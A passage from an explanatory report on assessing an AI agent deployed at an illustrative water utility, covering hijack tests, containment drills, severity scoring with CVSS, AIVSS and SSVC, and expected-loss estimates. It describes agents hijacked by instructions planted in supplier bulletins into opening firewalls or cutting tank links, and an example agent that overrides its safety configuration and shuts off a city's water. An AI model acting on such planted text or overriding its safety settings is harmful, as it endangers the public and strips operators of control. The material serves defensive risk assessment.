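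The pump exemption shows how the step count can mislead. Once the agent can edit the gateway, a second route runs from bulletin to agent to gateway to controller. This route also has three steps, so the distance to the controller is unchanged, even though the new route has no person on it. Dehghantanha counts every step equally by default but allows other weights. An assessor could give a human check more weight, but there is little evidence for deciding how much more.

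The retrieval risk score applies to the documents an agent has fetched for a task:

retrieval risk score = sum of (agent's reliance on each document × that document's risk)

The score is the sum of each document's risk multiplied by the share of the agent's reliance on it, with the shares adding up to 1. A document's risk might depend on where it came from and whether it contains commands. Suppose the agent relies 50% on a staff ticket with a risk of 0.1, 20% on an alarm with a risk of 0.1 and 30% on a supplier's bulletin with a risk of 0.8. The score is 0.31. If the score goes above a chosen limit, the software could restrict the agent's tools or require a person's approval.

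Measuring how much the agent relied on each document is the hard part. Dehghantanha suggests using the model's internal attention or each document's share of citations, but a utility that rents its model can't inspect the attention, and a hijacked agent might barely cite the bulletin that hijacked it. If the bulletin's share of citations were only 5%, the score would fall to 0.135 just when the bulletin had the most influence. Even an accurate score would be an early warning rather than a measure of harm.

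The survey defines these metrics without giving values for working agents. A utility can therefore use them to compare two versions of its own agent, but it has no outside standard for a good score.

### How far the agent can reach

Reach is the number of devices and accounts that the agent can change, directly or through something else it can change. TechInformed reports that CISA, the NSA and allied agencies have warned organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advised them to start with low-risk tasks. The utility can use reach to check how broad the agent's access is.

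Suppose the illustrative agent can edit one firewall and four routers at the main site. It can also write to a configuration server, which sends settings to 30 routers at remote sites. The agent's reach is therefore 36 devices, although an assessor who looked only at its direct permissions would count six. The tank's main link runs through one of the four local routers and its backup link through a remote one, so a single hijack of the agent could cut both.

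The utility then removes the agent's permission to write to the configuration server. The testers repeat their attacks, each time asking for a change to the firewall at the main site.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Privilege-escalation distance | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Reach | 36 devices | 5 devices |
| Tank links the agent can cut | 2 | 1 |

The success rate stays the same, apart from chance variation, because the model is just as easy to fool and the agent can still reach the firewall. However, an attacker can no longer use the agent to blind the operators completely. If some of the test bulletins had asked for changes to remote routers, those attacks would now fail and the success rate would fall too. The drawback is that staff will have to repair faults at remote sites without the agent.

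A plain count gives a router in an empty office the same weight as one that carries tank readings. The last row of the table is therefore more informative, and the assessor should add a similar row for each unacceptable loss. The data comes from permission files and device settings. Forgotten old accounts are the usual cause of undercounting.

### Detection, containment and recovery

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident handling into detection, response and recovery. Detection includes checking that the monitors work. Response covers collecting evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. Recovery requires the organisation to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. The agencies wrote these practices for control incidents, which they define to exclude hijacks, but the same stages also suit hijacks because the practices build on NIST's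 general guidance for cyber incidents.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time someone recognises the problem − time of the first harmful change | Router log and control-room log | Stopping the clock at an alarm that nobody read |
| Time to contain | Time someone or something stops the attack − time of the first harmful change | Account, router and plant logs | Leaving out the attacks that nobody contained |
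| Share contained | Staged attacks contained ÷ attacks staged | Drill records | Telling the staff when to expect the drill |
| Time to restore service manually | Time service resumes without the agent − time service stopped | Timed drills with field crews | Using the best crew on a quiet weekday |

All of these depend on logs that the agent can't alter. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, advises organisations to send their logs to a separate system and protect them from tampering. According to the alert, CISA has responded to numerous intrusions that attackers partly automated with agents, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. The techniques are familiar, but the attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so a containment time that was adequate for a human intruder may now be too long.

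One remedy in the alert is to decide in advance who may take which containment actions, and to test those actions. Suppose an operator on the night shift spots the hijack after five minutes but needs a manager's permission to disable the agent's account. If the manager takes 40 minutes to answer the phone, the time to contain is at least 45 minutes. Microsoft lists "containment before investigation" among the incident response principles that apply to AI unchanged. The operator should disable the account first and find out later which bulletin caused the hijack.

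A monitor built on a language model can also fail. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October practices caution against relying solely on AI to watch other AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, had told Congress that leading AI companies do almost exactly that in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The utility can measure its dependence on the AI monitor by running some drills with the monitor switched off. If detection time rises from four minutes to four hours, the operators have little ability to notice a hijack themselves.

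Dehghantanha recommends regular "fire-drills", in which testers cause a safe fault, such as an endless loop, and time how long it takes to stop the agent. The utility should also stage a single router change that looks like routine maintenance, which is a harder test because a loop is easier to notice.

### Sixty staged hijacks

At a success rate of 0.5%, the utility's testers would need about 12,000 attempts to get 60 real hijacks. They can save time by using a script instead of the model in drills on the test range, as in the test for backdoors. The range has a simulated tank that runs dry three hours after the links fail unless someone adjusts the pumps. An ordinary shift of operators responds, and an attack counts as contained if they regain control of the water level in time.

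The testers stage 60 hijacks and the operators contain 54. The other 6, or 10%, end in a loss of water on the range. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is about 5% to 20%. The 10% is a share of *successful hijacks*, while the 0.5% is the share of *attempts* that hijack the agent.

The interval is valid only if the 60 drills are independent. If the testers wrote 12 different attacks and staged each of them five times, drills of the same attack would probably have similar results. With a correlation of 0.3, as in the hijack tests, the 60 drills would give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 27%.

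The testers should also look at the six failures individually. Suppose they staged 40 hijacks during the day and 20 at night, and all six failures happened at night. The night shift then failed to contain 30% of its hijacks (interval about 15% to 52%). The overall figure of 10% describes neither shift, and it understates the risk from an attacker who knows the utility's routine and will therefore strike at night.

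Average containment times can hide the same failures. The median for the 54 contained hijacks might be 25 minutes, but that excludes the other six, which have no containment time. Dehghantanha recommends reporting high percentiles as well as the median. With all 60 drills included, the 95th percentile is "more than three hours", however quickly the operators contained the other 54.

Containing a hijack doesn't necessarily restore the service. Disabling the agent's account prevents further changes, but the links it cut are still down, and someone may have to drive to the tank to read the level from a gauge. The testers should therefore time the recovery with a real crew making the drive. They should separately time how long the agent stays off, because the utility could have water flowing again in two hours but not restart the agent for two weeks. Johnson reports that the October practices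 call for executives to be personally involved in decisions to restart a project, after being told the risks.

### Failures without an attacker

The agent at a water utility will handle tickets every day, though most days will pass without an attack. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, defines an AI incident as undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that results in actual or potential harm, so an incident doesn't require an attacker. It warns that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

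The simplest measure is the rate of wrong actions on ordinary inputs:

wrong actions per 1,000 tickets = 1,000 × tickets with a wrong action ÷ all ordinary tickets

If the illustrative agent handles 300 tickets a week and wrongly blocks legitimate traffic on two in every 1,000, it will do so about 31 times a year. Testers can estimate the rate by replaying last year's tickets on the range and having an engineer mark the results. A common mistake is to mark every departure from last year's solution as wrong, when the agent may have found a better one. The rate can also rise over time. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that models may become less accurate as they receive data unlike their training data, which can happen when the plant's processes change.

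An AI agent can cause harm without issuing a command. If its language model invents a plausible reading, an operator may wrongly believe that a tank is full and let it run dry. Neither the unsafe action rate nor the rate of wrong actions would include this error. Testers can count such errors by comparing the figures in the agent's summaries with the sensor records. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including what they can see and hear.

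An agent that often fails at ordinary work can appear more secure. When Wang and colleagues started a browser agent directly at a planted instruction, attacks succeeded 97% of the time, but the rate fell to 71% when the agent had to begin at the shop's home page, apparently because it often went wrong before it reached the instruction. They also reran a sample of tasks without planted instructions to see how often the agents failed anyway, and the utility's testers need the same baseline.

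For behaviour outside the operational design domain, Dehghantanha offers the out-of-role action rate, which is the number of actions the agent's written role doesn't allow divided by its total number of actions. The assessor can calculate it by comparing the agent's log with the staff roster, the storm alerts and the status of the tank links. The denominator matters here too. Suppose the agent took 9,000 actions last year, and four of them were router changes during storm alerts, when it should only give advice. The out-of-role rate is 0.04%. But if the alerts lasted 12 hours in total, the agent broke the rule on average once every three hours that the rule applied. In a year without storms, the rate would be zero even if the agent would break the rule during a storm.

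The utility also has to plan for the agent not working at all:

availability = hours the agent works ÷ hours the utility needs it

An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outage a year. Those hours would hardly matter if they were spread over many quiet afternoons, but a flood could cut the connection to the vendor on the night the operators are busiest. Vendors may also count a service as available whenever it responds, even with wrong answers. An attacker could cause an outage by making the agent run up charges until it reaches a spending limit. Dehghantanha proposes measuring the expected cost of such an attack over a fixed period.

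A drill gives the utility better evidence than an availability figure. Managers switch the agent off without notice, with extra staff standing by, and time how long the operators take to clear a typical set of faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on manual control or traditional automation. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need. The utility should repeat the drill every few months with different operators, because operators who did well in the agent's first month may since have lost some of those skills.

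False alarms cause a slower kind of failure. Suppose the agent raises 40 alarms in a night and two are genuine. Each of the two operators then has to deal with 19 false ones:

false alarms per operator per shift = false alarms ÷ operators on duty

CISA and ASD's ACSC explain that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further human error or unnecessary downtime. The data on false alarms comes from the alarm log, as long as someone records how each alarm turned out. A common error is to call an alarm false because nobody found a cause before the shift ended.

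False alarms can also undo an improvement in detection. A more sensitive monitor may catch staged hijacks ten minutes sooner on the range, where operators see few other alarms, but on a real night its extra false alarms could make them slower to respond. Testers can check for this by inserting test alarms on quiet and busy nights and comparing response times. They can test approvals similarly, by mixing harmful orders with routine ones on the range and checking whether operators catch them as often at the end of a shift as at the start.

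### What engineers already measure

Most of these measures are older than language models. Reliability engineers already track failures per demand, availability and time to repair, and many control rooms count alarms per operator. Incident responders measure how long it takes to detect and contain an intrusion and restore the service. Counting reach mostly means auditing account privileges. The unsafe action rate and the retrieval risk score are newer, and they require the utility to write down what its agent may do and which documents it should distrust.

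Established reliability figures also depend on conditions that an agent may not meet. A pump stays much the same from month to month, so its failure record helps predict future failures, but an agent's record may be of little use after its model changes. A broken pump is also fairly easy to recognise, whereas an agent can make a harmful change and report that all is well. Microsoft recommends extra monitoring for AI, such as watching for unusual outputs and sudden increases in user complaints.

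NIST lists updating its cybersecurity incident response guidelines among the areas for future work after a workshop in May 2026. In the meantime, the utility could add two columns to its outage log to record whether the agent contributed to each outage and how long the operators took to manage without it.

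## Scoring the severity of individual findings

Tests and drills might turn up 30 findings at the example utility. One is an outdated library on the approval gateway, another is a bulletin that makes the agent open the firewall, and a third is a log that sometimes misses entries. The staff can't fix everything this week, so they have to decide which to fix first. Security teams usually start by giving each flaw a severity score, most often with CVSS.

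### What CVSS rates

Hardware and software vendors developed the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) so that everyone would rate flaws in the same way. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, sets out the current rules in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

To get the Base score, an assessor answers eleven questions. Five are about how easily someone could exploit the flaw: where they can attack from, what protections they must get past, what conditions must hold, what privileges they need and how much a user must do. The other six are about the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any "subsequent system" that the attack affects. A calculator turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists scores up to 3.9 as Low, from 4.0 as Medium,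 from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. Many sets of answers produce the same score, so FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers too.

The Base score assumes a reasonable worst case, because a vendor doesn't know how each customer will install the product. Customers are supposed to adjust the score. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw in a network device scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack. Customers can also lower the score when no exploit is known. The default assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although according to the guide only 3% to 5% of catalogued flaws have a known one.

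CVSS leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost. FIRST expects organisations to weigh those separately, so a CVSS score was never meant to be a complete measure of risk.

### Why findings about agents fit badly

Hijacking succeeds only some of the time, and CVSS scores barely reflect this. The Attack Complexity metric explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attack needs. The Attack Requirements metric has a value for attacks that may need several tries, but it is the same value whether the attack works half the time or once in 2,000 tries. In FIRST's example of the network device, also choosing this value leaves the score at 7.7.

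Even the complexity question is hard to answer for a hijack. "Low" means that the attacker can expect repeatable success, and "High" means that the attack always fails unless the attacker gets around some protection. A bulletin that works in 0.5% of attempts fits neither description well, so two competent assessors could choose differently.

Teams that use CVSS also usually close a finding by patching the vulnerability. A hijacking finding has no patch, so it either stays on the list permanently or someone removes it, still unfixed, because they are tired of seeing it.

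The largest problem is that severity depends on the agent's permissions, which differ between customers. FIRST tells vendors to score a flaw as if the product were in the configuration that the attack needs. A vendor of a general-purpose agent would therefore have to assume very generous permissions, and most hijacking flaws would probably be scored High or Critical for every customer. Permissions are also a growing concern among security specialists. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, moved "excessive agency" (giving an AI system more power than its job requires) from sixth to third in its 2026 list for language models.

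### AIVSS, step by step

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to fix this by starting with a CVSS score and raising it according to what the agent can do. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the draft would reach version 1.0 in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and that still appears to be the latest version as of early December.

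OWASP asks assessors to score ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). In one of its worked examples, which resembles the illustrative utility's situation, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an autonomous water-treatment agent. The agent then shuts down a city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The table gives OWASP's scores for that agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Water case |
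|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on critical systems without human sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of plant equipment | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 |
| Context | Wide-ranging data about its surroundings drives its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to different actions, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
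| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| Factor sum | | 7.5 |

The assessor then calculates an uplift and the final score:

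uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration and 0.5 if no exploit is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Protections count as strong only if they are validated and reliably enforced. The default is 1, so assessors must show that protections work to use a lower factor.

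The CVSS Base score for the water case is 6.9, which leaves a gap of 3.1 below the maximum:

uplift = 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 2.26

The total is 9.16, which rounds to 9.2, so the flaw's rating rises from Medium to Critical. With partial mitigation the score is 7.6 (High), and with strong mitigation it is 6.1 (Medium).

### What the formula does to a list of findings

Suppose the water-treatment agent has many flaws and the same factor scores apply to all of them. Before mitigation, the formula simplifies to:

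AIVSS = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS

A trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 7.3, so no finding about this agent can fall below High. Any flaw with a CVSS score above 6.1 would be rated Critical. Differences between flaws shrink to about a quarter of their original size, which makes it harder to decide which flaw to fix first.

OWASP's ten examples show the same compression even though their factor scores vary. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. The uplift reverses the order of only one pair, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings. A failure that cascades between agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and passes an impersonation attack, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both are Critical under AIVSS, and OWASP advises readers to ignore differences within a band.

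Mitigation has a much larger effect on the result. The next table uses the water agent's factor scores.

| CVSS Base score | Weak or no mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 (High) | 6.3 (Medium) | 5.1 (Medium) |
| 4.0 | 8.4 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) | 5.6 (Medium) |
| 6.9 | 9.2 (Critical) | 7.6 (High) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| 10.0 | 10.0 (Critical) | 8.3 (High) | 6.7 (Medium) |

With strong mitigation, every finding about this agent is rated Medium, from the most trivial to the worst possible. The water case scores 6.1, below its CVSS score of 6.9, although OWASP describes CVSS as the "baseline risk floor". Choosing "strong" instead of "partial" lowers the score by 1.5 points. Without mitigation, the CVSS score would have to change by more than five points to have the same effect.

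The formula does not include a measured attack success rate. If a new model cut the hijack rate from 50% to 0.5%, the score would change only if the assessor counted the improvement as mitigation. The non-determinism factor can even move the score in the wrong direction. An agent that followed a planted instruction every time would get 0 for that factor, while one that followed it unpredictably would get 1, which adds 0.3 points in the water case. This is odd, since OWASP itself argues that agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability".

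Evidence of real attacks also barely changes the score. If criminals began using the attack in the water case, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the score would still round to 9.2. OWASP keeps the step small because attackers can write many exploits for agents in plain language, so they can quickly use a published demonstration. That reasoning is fair for hijacking, but it means the score barely distinguishes a flaw attackers are using today from one they might use next month.

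### Arithmetic on ranked labels

OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The difference between 5 and 6 may not represent as much harm as the difference between 9 and 10. CVSS scores are also ordinal, yet the formula subtracts them from 10 and multiplies the result.

The order in which AIVSS ranks two findings can depend on how CVSS spaces its scores, even if the CVSS ranking stays the same. Suppose flaw A has a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 8, while flaw B has a CVSS score of 7.5 and a factor sum of 5. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, A gets an AIVSS score of 9.1 and B gets 8.7. If the designers of CVSS had spaced the scale differently, keeping every flaw in the same order but giving A a 3.0 and B the same 7.5, A's AIVSS score would be 8.4, below B's.

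*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a prioritisation tool, uses the same ten factors but avoids the problem by sorting findings into groups instead of calculating with their CVSS scores.

### Disputed entries in the water case

Khlaaf's warning that threat scoring is subjective applies to OWASP's own example. OWASP gives the water agent a full point for self-modification because the agent overrides its safety configuration, but under OWASP's scoring guide, an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets half a point. OWASP also gives it a full point for working with other agents, but the explanation mentions only "downstream physical infrastructure systems", such as pumps, which aren't agents. A second assessor could reasonably give 0.5 and 0 for these two factors. That would lower the factor sum to 6 and the score to 8.7, making the finding High instead of Critical.

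The CVSS part of the example is also debatable, because OWASP records no effect on subsequent systems even though a city loses its water. FIRST's rules partly justify this. They count two systems as one if the first exists only to serve the second, so an assessor might treat the agent and the treatment plant as a single system, whose losses of integrity and availability OWASP already rates as high. But that reading conflicts with the full point for multi-agent interaction, which depends on the plant's equipment being separate from the agent.

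CVSS 4.0 accounts for harm to people in the Environmental metrics, which customers fill in, and not in the Base score. The Environmental metrics include a "Safety" value for effects on subsequent systems, which FIRST says to use when an attack could predictably cause major injuries to at least one person. Shutting off the water to a city, including its hospitals, seems likely to qualify. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* links the growing interest in safety metrics to a cyberattack on the operational technology of a US water utility.

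AIVSS uses only the Base score, so an assessor who follows the procedure correctly cannot include the Safety value. The assessor could include effects on other computer systems, but this would make little difference. If it raised the Base score by two points, to 8.9, the AIVSS score would rise from 9.2 to 9.7.

### OWASP's replies

OWASP anticipates several of these objections. It tells readers to act on the severity band and ignore the decimal, and never to average scores across findings. Both are good rules, and the second would stop a vendor from hiding one Critical flaw among twenty Low ones. The first helps less than it seems to, because disputes over two factors were enough to move the water case into another band, and bands do little to help rank findings when nearly all of them are High or Critical.

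OWASP also calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a "provisional anchor". It chose the value by consensus and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. Until then, the 33% reduction for strong mitigation is a guess, not evidence that a particular protection removes a third of the risk.

OWASP's best argument for AIVSS concerns findings that score much higher under AIVSS than under CVSS. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP explains that the owner should respond to such a gap by restricting the agent, for example by reducing its tools or adding human oversight, because patching the underlying flaw won't help much, and this advice is sound for hijacking.

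The formula gives the owner little credit for reducing an agent's autonomy. If the water-treatment agent needed human approval for every action, its autonomy score would drop from 1 to 0, but its AIVSS score would drop only from 9.2 to 8.9. If an assessor instead counted the same approval rule as a strong mitigation, the AIVSS score would drop from 9.2 to 6.1. An assessor could also do both and count one safeguard twice. The list of ten factors will therefore be more useful to the utility than the total, because it shows which permissions to look at.

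Spektion, a software security company outside the project, argues that AIVSS is hard to adopt, that its scores go out of date as AI tools change, and that it needs a published CVE to start from. The last claim is too strong, since an assessor needs only a CVSS score, which anyone can calculate, and OWASP scores ten invented scenarios that have no CVE. The complaint about outdated scores is more convincing, because a single vendor update could change several of the ten factors.

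### A decision tree for the same case

The main alternative to a score is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an organisation answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* contains an example for organisations that run software made by others. (CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities.) The tree has four questions:

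- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has someone published a way to do it?
- How exposed is the system to attackers?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- How badly could it affect people's safety and the organisation's mission?

The possible answers make 72 combinations, each leading to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means putting all resources into the fix.

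OWASP applies the multiplier for a published demonstration to its water case, so it is fair to assume that one exists. The attacker has to go through a maintenance laptop, so exposure is "controlled" and the attack is probably not automatable. The impact is "very high" because a water utility fails in its mission if it can't deliver water. Together, these ratings give an outcome of "scheduled".

That may seem relaxed for a flaw that can turn off a city's water, and AIVSS rates the same flaw as Critical. The two methods disagree because the tree gives much more weight to the likelihood of an attack. The outcome changes to "out-of-cycle" if attackers can automate the attack or start exploiting the flaw, though exploitation would leave the AIVSS score at 9.2. Whether attackers can automate the attack needs frequent review, because CISA warned in November that intruders already automate parts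 of their work with agents.

A utility that finds "scheduled" too slow can choose a more urgent priority. CERT/CC's *Tree customization* says that two teams may give the same combination different priorities, as long as each documents its choice and applies it consistently. The choice is still subjective, but managers can see exactly where they made it and debate one line of a table, rather than whether a 0.67 in AIVSS should be 0.7. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own version of the tree, which includes a separate question about effects on public well-being.

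SSVC also works better for a flaw that has no patch. CERT/CC tells users to reduce the danger in other ways and then answer the questions again. If the utility removed the agent's ability to shut down the supply, the impact might fall from "very high" to "low", which would change the outcome from "scheduled" to "defer". CERT/CC warns that such a fix lasts only until someone changes the setting back.

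The tree does not use a measured success rate as an input either, but drill results can help an assessor decide whether to rate exposure as "controlled". CERT/CC accepts a protection as a reason for that rating only if it reliably interrupts the attack, which requires staff to detect the attack quickly enough to respond. At the illustrative utility, operators failed to contain 30% of the hijacks staged at night, so an assessor would have trouble calling their response reliable.

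OWASP's AIVSS team is working on an SSVC approach for agents. It intends organisations to use this alongside AIVSS, with the SSVC decision tree helping them turn severity bands into decisions about repairs.

### Putting repairs in order

Severity scores are useful for deciding what to repair first, and a rough order is often enough. If the gateway's outdated library is rated Critical and the gap in the log is rated Low, the staff know to start with the library, and it hardly matters whether its exact score is 9.3 or 9.6. None of these methods produces an expected loss or the probability of an outage, so a manager can't add up the 30 scores to find out how dangerous the agent is.

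The utility does have to keep AIVSS and CVSS Base scores separate. OWASP warns that they aren't directly comparable, although both run from 0 to 10 and use the same names for their bands. An AIVSS score of 9.2 for the bulletin that opens the firewall therefore doesn't outrank a CVSS score of 8.7 for the library. SSVC is more convenient for a mixed list because its outcomes are actions, and "out-of-cycle" means the same for a library as for an agent.

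Findings can also be more serious in combination. A missing log entry looks minor on its own, but if it would have revealed a hijack, the staff should fix it along with the hijacking problem. One repair may also resolve several findings. If a Critical finding needs three weeks of work by the vendor, but an administrator could resolve two High findings in an hour by removing the agent's firewall access, the utility should remove the access the same day it asks the vendor to start work.

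## Estimating the risk of the whole deployment

To estimate how often the example utility should expect an outage, an assessor has to combine the hijack tests, the containment drills and a judgement about how often anyone will attack. The simplest method is to multiply along the chain of events that leads from a planted instruction to a loss of water:

expected loss per year = hostile inputs per year × share that succeed × share of those not contained × loss per uncontained hijack

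A hostile input is any bulletin or ticket containing a planted instruction that the agent reads. Suppose the utility expects 200 of these a year. The testers hijacked the agent in 0.5% of attempts, and the operators failed to contain 10% of the hijacks staged in drills. The expected number of harmful events is then:

200 × 0.5% × 10% = 0.1 per year

That is one loss of water every ten years on average. If each one leaves 5,000 homes without water for six hours, the expected loss is 3,000 home-hours a year (a home-hour is one home without water for one hour). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar calculation, which multiplies a benchmark failure rate by how common the situation is in real use and by the severity of the harm. It calls the method "explicitly illustrative", and the calculation here is illustrative too.

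Testing the agent cannot supply the figure of 200 inputs. The utility can count the planted instructions that staff have found in old bulletins, but this misses the ones nobody noticed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break attack volume into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. They developed their method mainly to model criminals who use AI as a tool, but the distinction is useful here too. The 200 inputs could come from 200 attackers who each try once, or from four who each try 50 times. The formula gives 0.1 either way, but it is less reliable for the four attackers, because one who finds a working bulletin will send it again.

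When estimating the expected loss per hijack, the assessor should multiply the share of hijacks that operators fail to contain by the average loss from those hijacks, not by the average potential loss across all hijacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a capable attacker suppresses logs and races the people trying to repair the damage, so containment is worst when the damage is greatest. Suppose nine in ten hijacks are crude. Operators fail to contain 5% of these, and each failure causes a loss of 10,000 home-hours. The rest are skilled. Operators fail to contain 55% of them, and each failure causes a loss of 60,000 home-hours. Overall, operators fail to contain 10% of hijacks. Multiplying that share by the average potential loss across all hijacks, 15,000 home-hours, gives 1,500 per hijack. The true expected loss is 3,750,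 because more than half of the uncontained hijacks are skilled. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) avoids this error by making each factor conditional on the events before it.

The utility needs a separate chain for accidents. The agent wrongly blocks legitimate traffic about 31 times a year. If one block in 500 empties a tank, accidents cause another 0.06 losses of water a year, bringing the total to 0.16. Srivastava notes that expected losses can be added this way even when their causes are related, provided nobody counts the same loss twice.

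Whether 0.16 is bad depends on the alternative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with attackers who use AI, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. If the engineers who used to do the agent's work caused or failed to prevent 0.2 losses of water a year, the agent has made the supply slightly safer.

### How far off the estimate could be

The estimate of 0.1 harmful events a year is imprecise. After a correction for repeated runs of the same scenarios, the hijack test results were compatible with a true success rate between 0.07% and 3.4%. With the other factors unchanged, that range gives 0.014 to 0.68 harmful events a year, or between about one every 70 years and one every 18 months.

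Even this range covers only the attacks that the testers tried. In CAISI's experiment, new attacks raised the success rate on one agent from 11% to 81%, a factor of about 7.4. If a better attacker raised the illustrative agent's rate by the same factor, the estimate would be 0.74 events a year, which is above the top of the range. The choice of attacker can therefore matter more than the sample size, because more runs with the same bulletins would narrow the range around 0.1 without showing the effect of better attacks.

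The utility's testers had already written their attacks for this agent, so a further 7.4-fold rise may be too pessimistic. But CAISI's result could also be applied to the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which rose about 34-fold in that experiment. The same rise in odds would take the utility's rate from 0.5% to about 15% and the estimate to almost three events a year, and nobody knows which estimate is more accurate.

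The other factors are uncertain too. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values together, thousands of times. Suppose the utility's assessor is 95% confident that the number of hostile inputs is within a factor of four of 200, the success rate within a factor of seven of 0.5%, and the uncontained share within a factor of three of 10%. Multiplying the lowest values together, and then the highest, gives a range of 0.001 to 8.4. This range is too wide because the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. If they vary independently and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95% range is about 0.007 to 1.4.

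The average of those simulated values is about 0.25, or 2.5 times the original estimate of 0.1, because the high values are much further above that estimate than the low ones are below it. An assessor who multiplies best guesses therefore tends to understate the expected number of events. The factors also may not be independent. If skilled attackers succeed and evade containment more often, the range is even wider.

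### A hazard risk index

An assessor who distrusts such figures can use broad classes instead. MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, rates each hazard by frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), which gives it a code such as 2B. Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on this standard, with severity definitions that also cover harms such as discrimination and "consequential error" affecting many people.

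Losing water for six hours might count as severity 2 (critical), or 1 if a hospital patient is likely to die. In Khlaaf's example, class C (occasional) covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten. An average of 0.1 events a year means a chance of just under 10% in any one year, so the hazard is 2C. The plant's engineers need to make only two judgements per hazard, which they can do in an afternoon. They can also rate harms that nobody wants to express in money or home-hours.

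The weak point is the width of the classes. If the utility cut the yearly chance from 9% to 1%, the hazard would still be 2C, so the code would not show managers the improvement. A rise from 9% to 11% would change the code to 2B, although the tests are far too imprecise to detect a change that small.

An index also rates each hazard separately, so ten ways of losing the tank readings might each be rated remote even though their combined likelihood is occasional. *MATRA* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents, addresses this by measuring both the easiest attack path and the total exposure across all feasible paths. If the utility blocks the easiest path and nine similar ones remain, the first measure barely changes, while the second shows the exposure that remains.

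### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents a risk as a diagram of connected probabilities. Each node is a variable with a few possible states, such as "contained" and "not contained". An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. When there is new evidence about a node, the software updates the probabilities of all related nodes.

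In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend these networks for deciding when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. Their example network covers phishing, with nodes for the attacker's side, such as how well the AI writes, and for the defender's, such as email filtering. It ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Because this network models an attacker misusing AI rather than the hijacking of a utility's own agent, the utility can use the method but not the probabilities.

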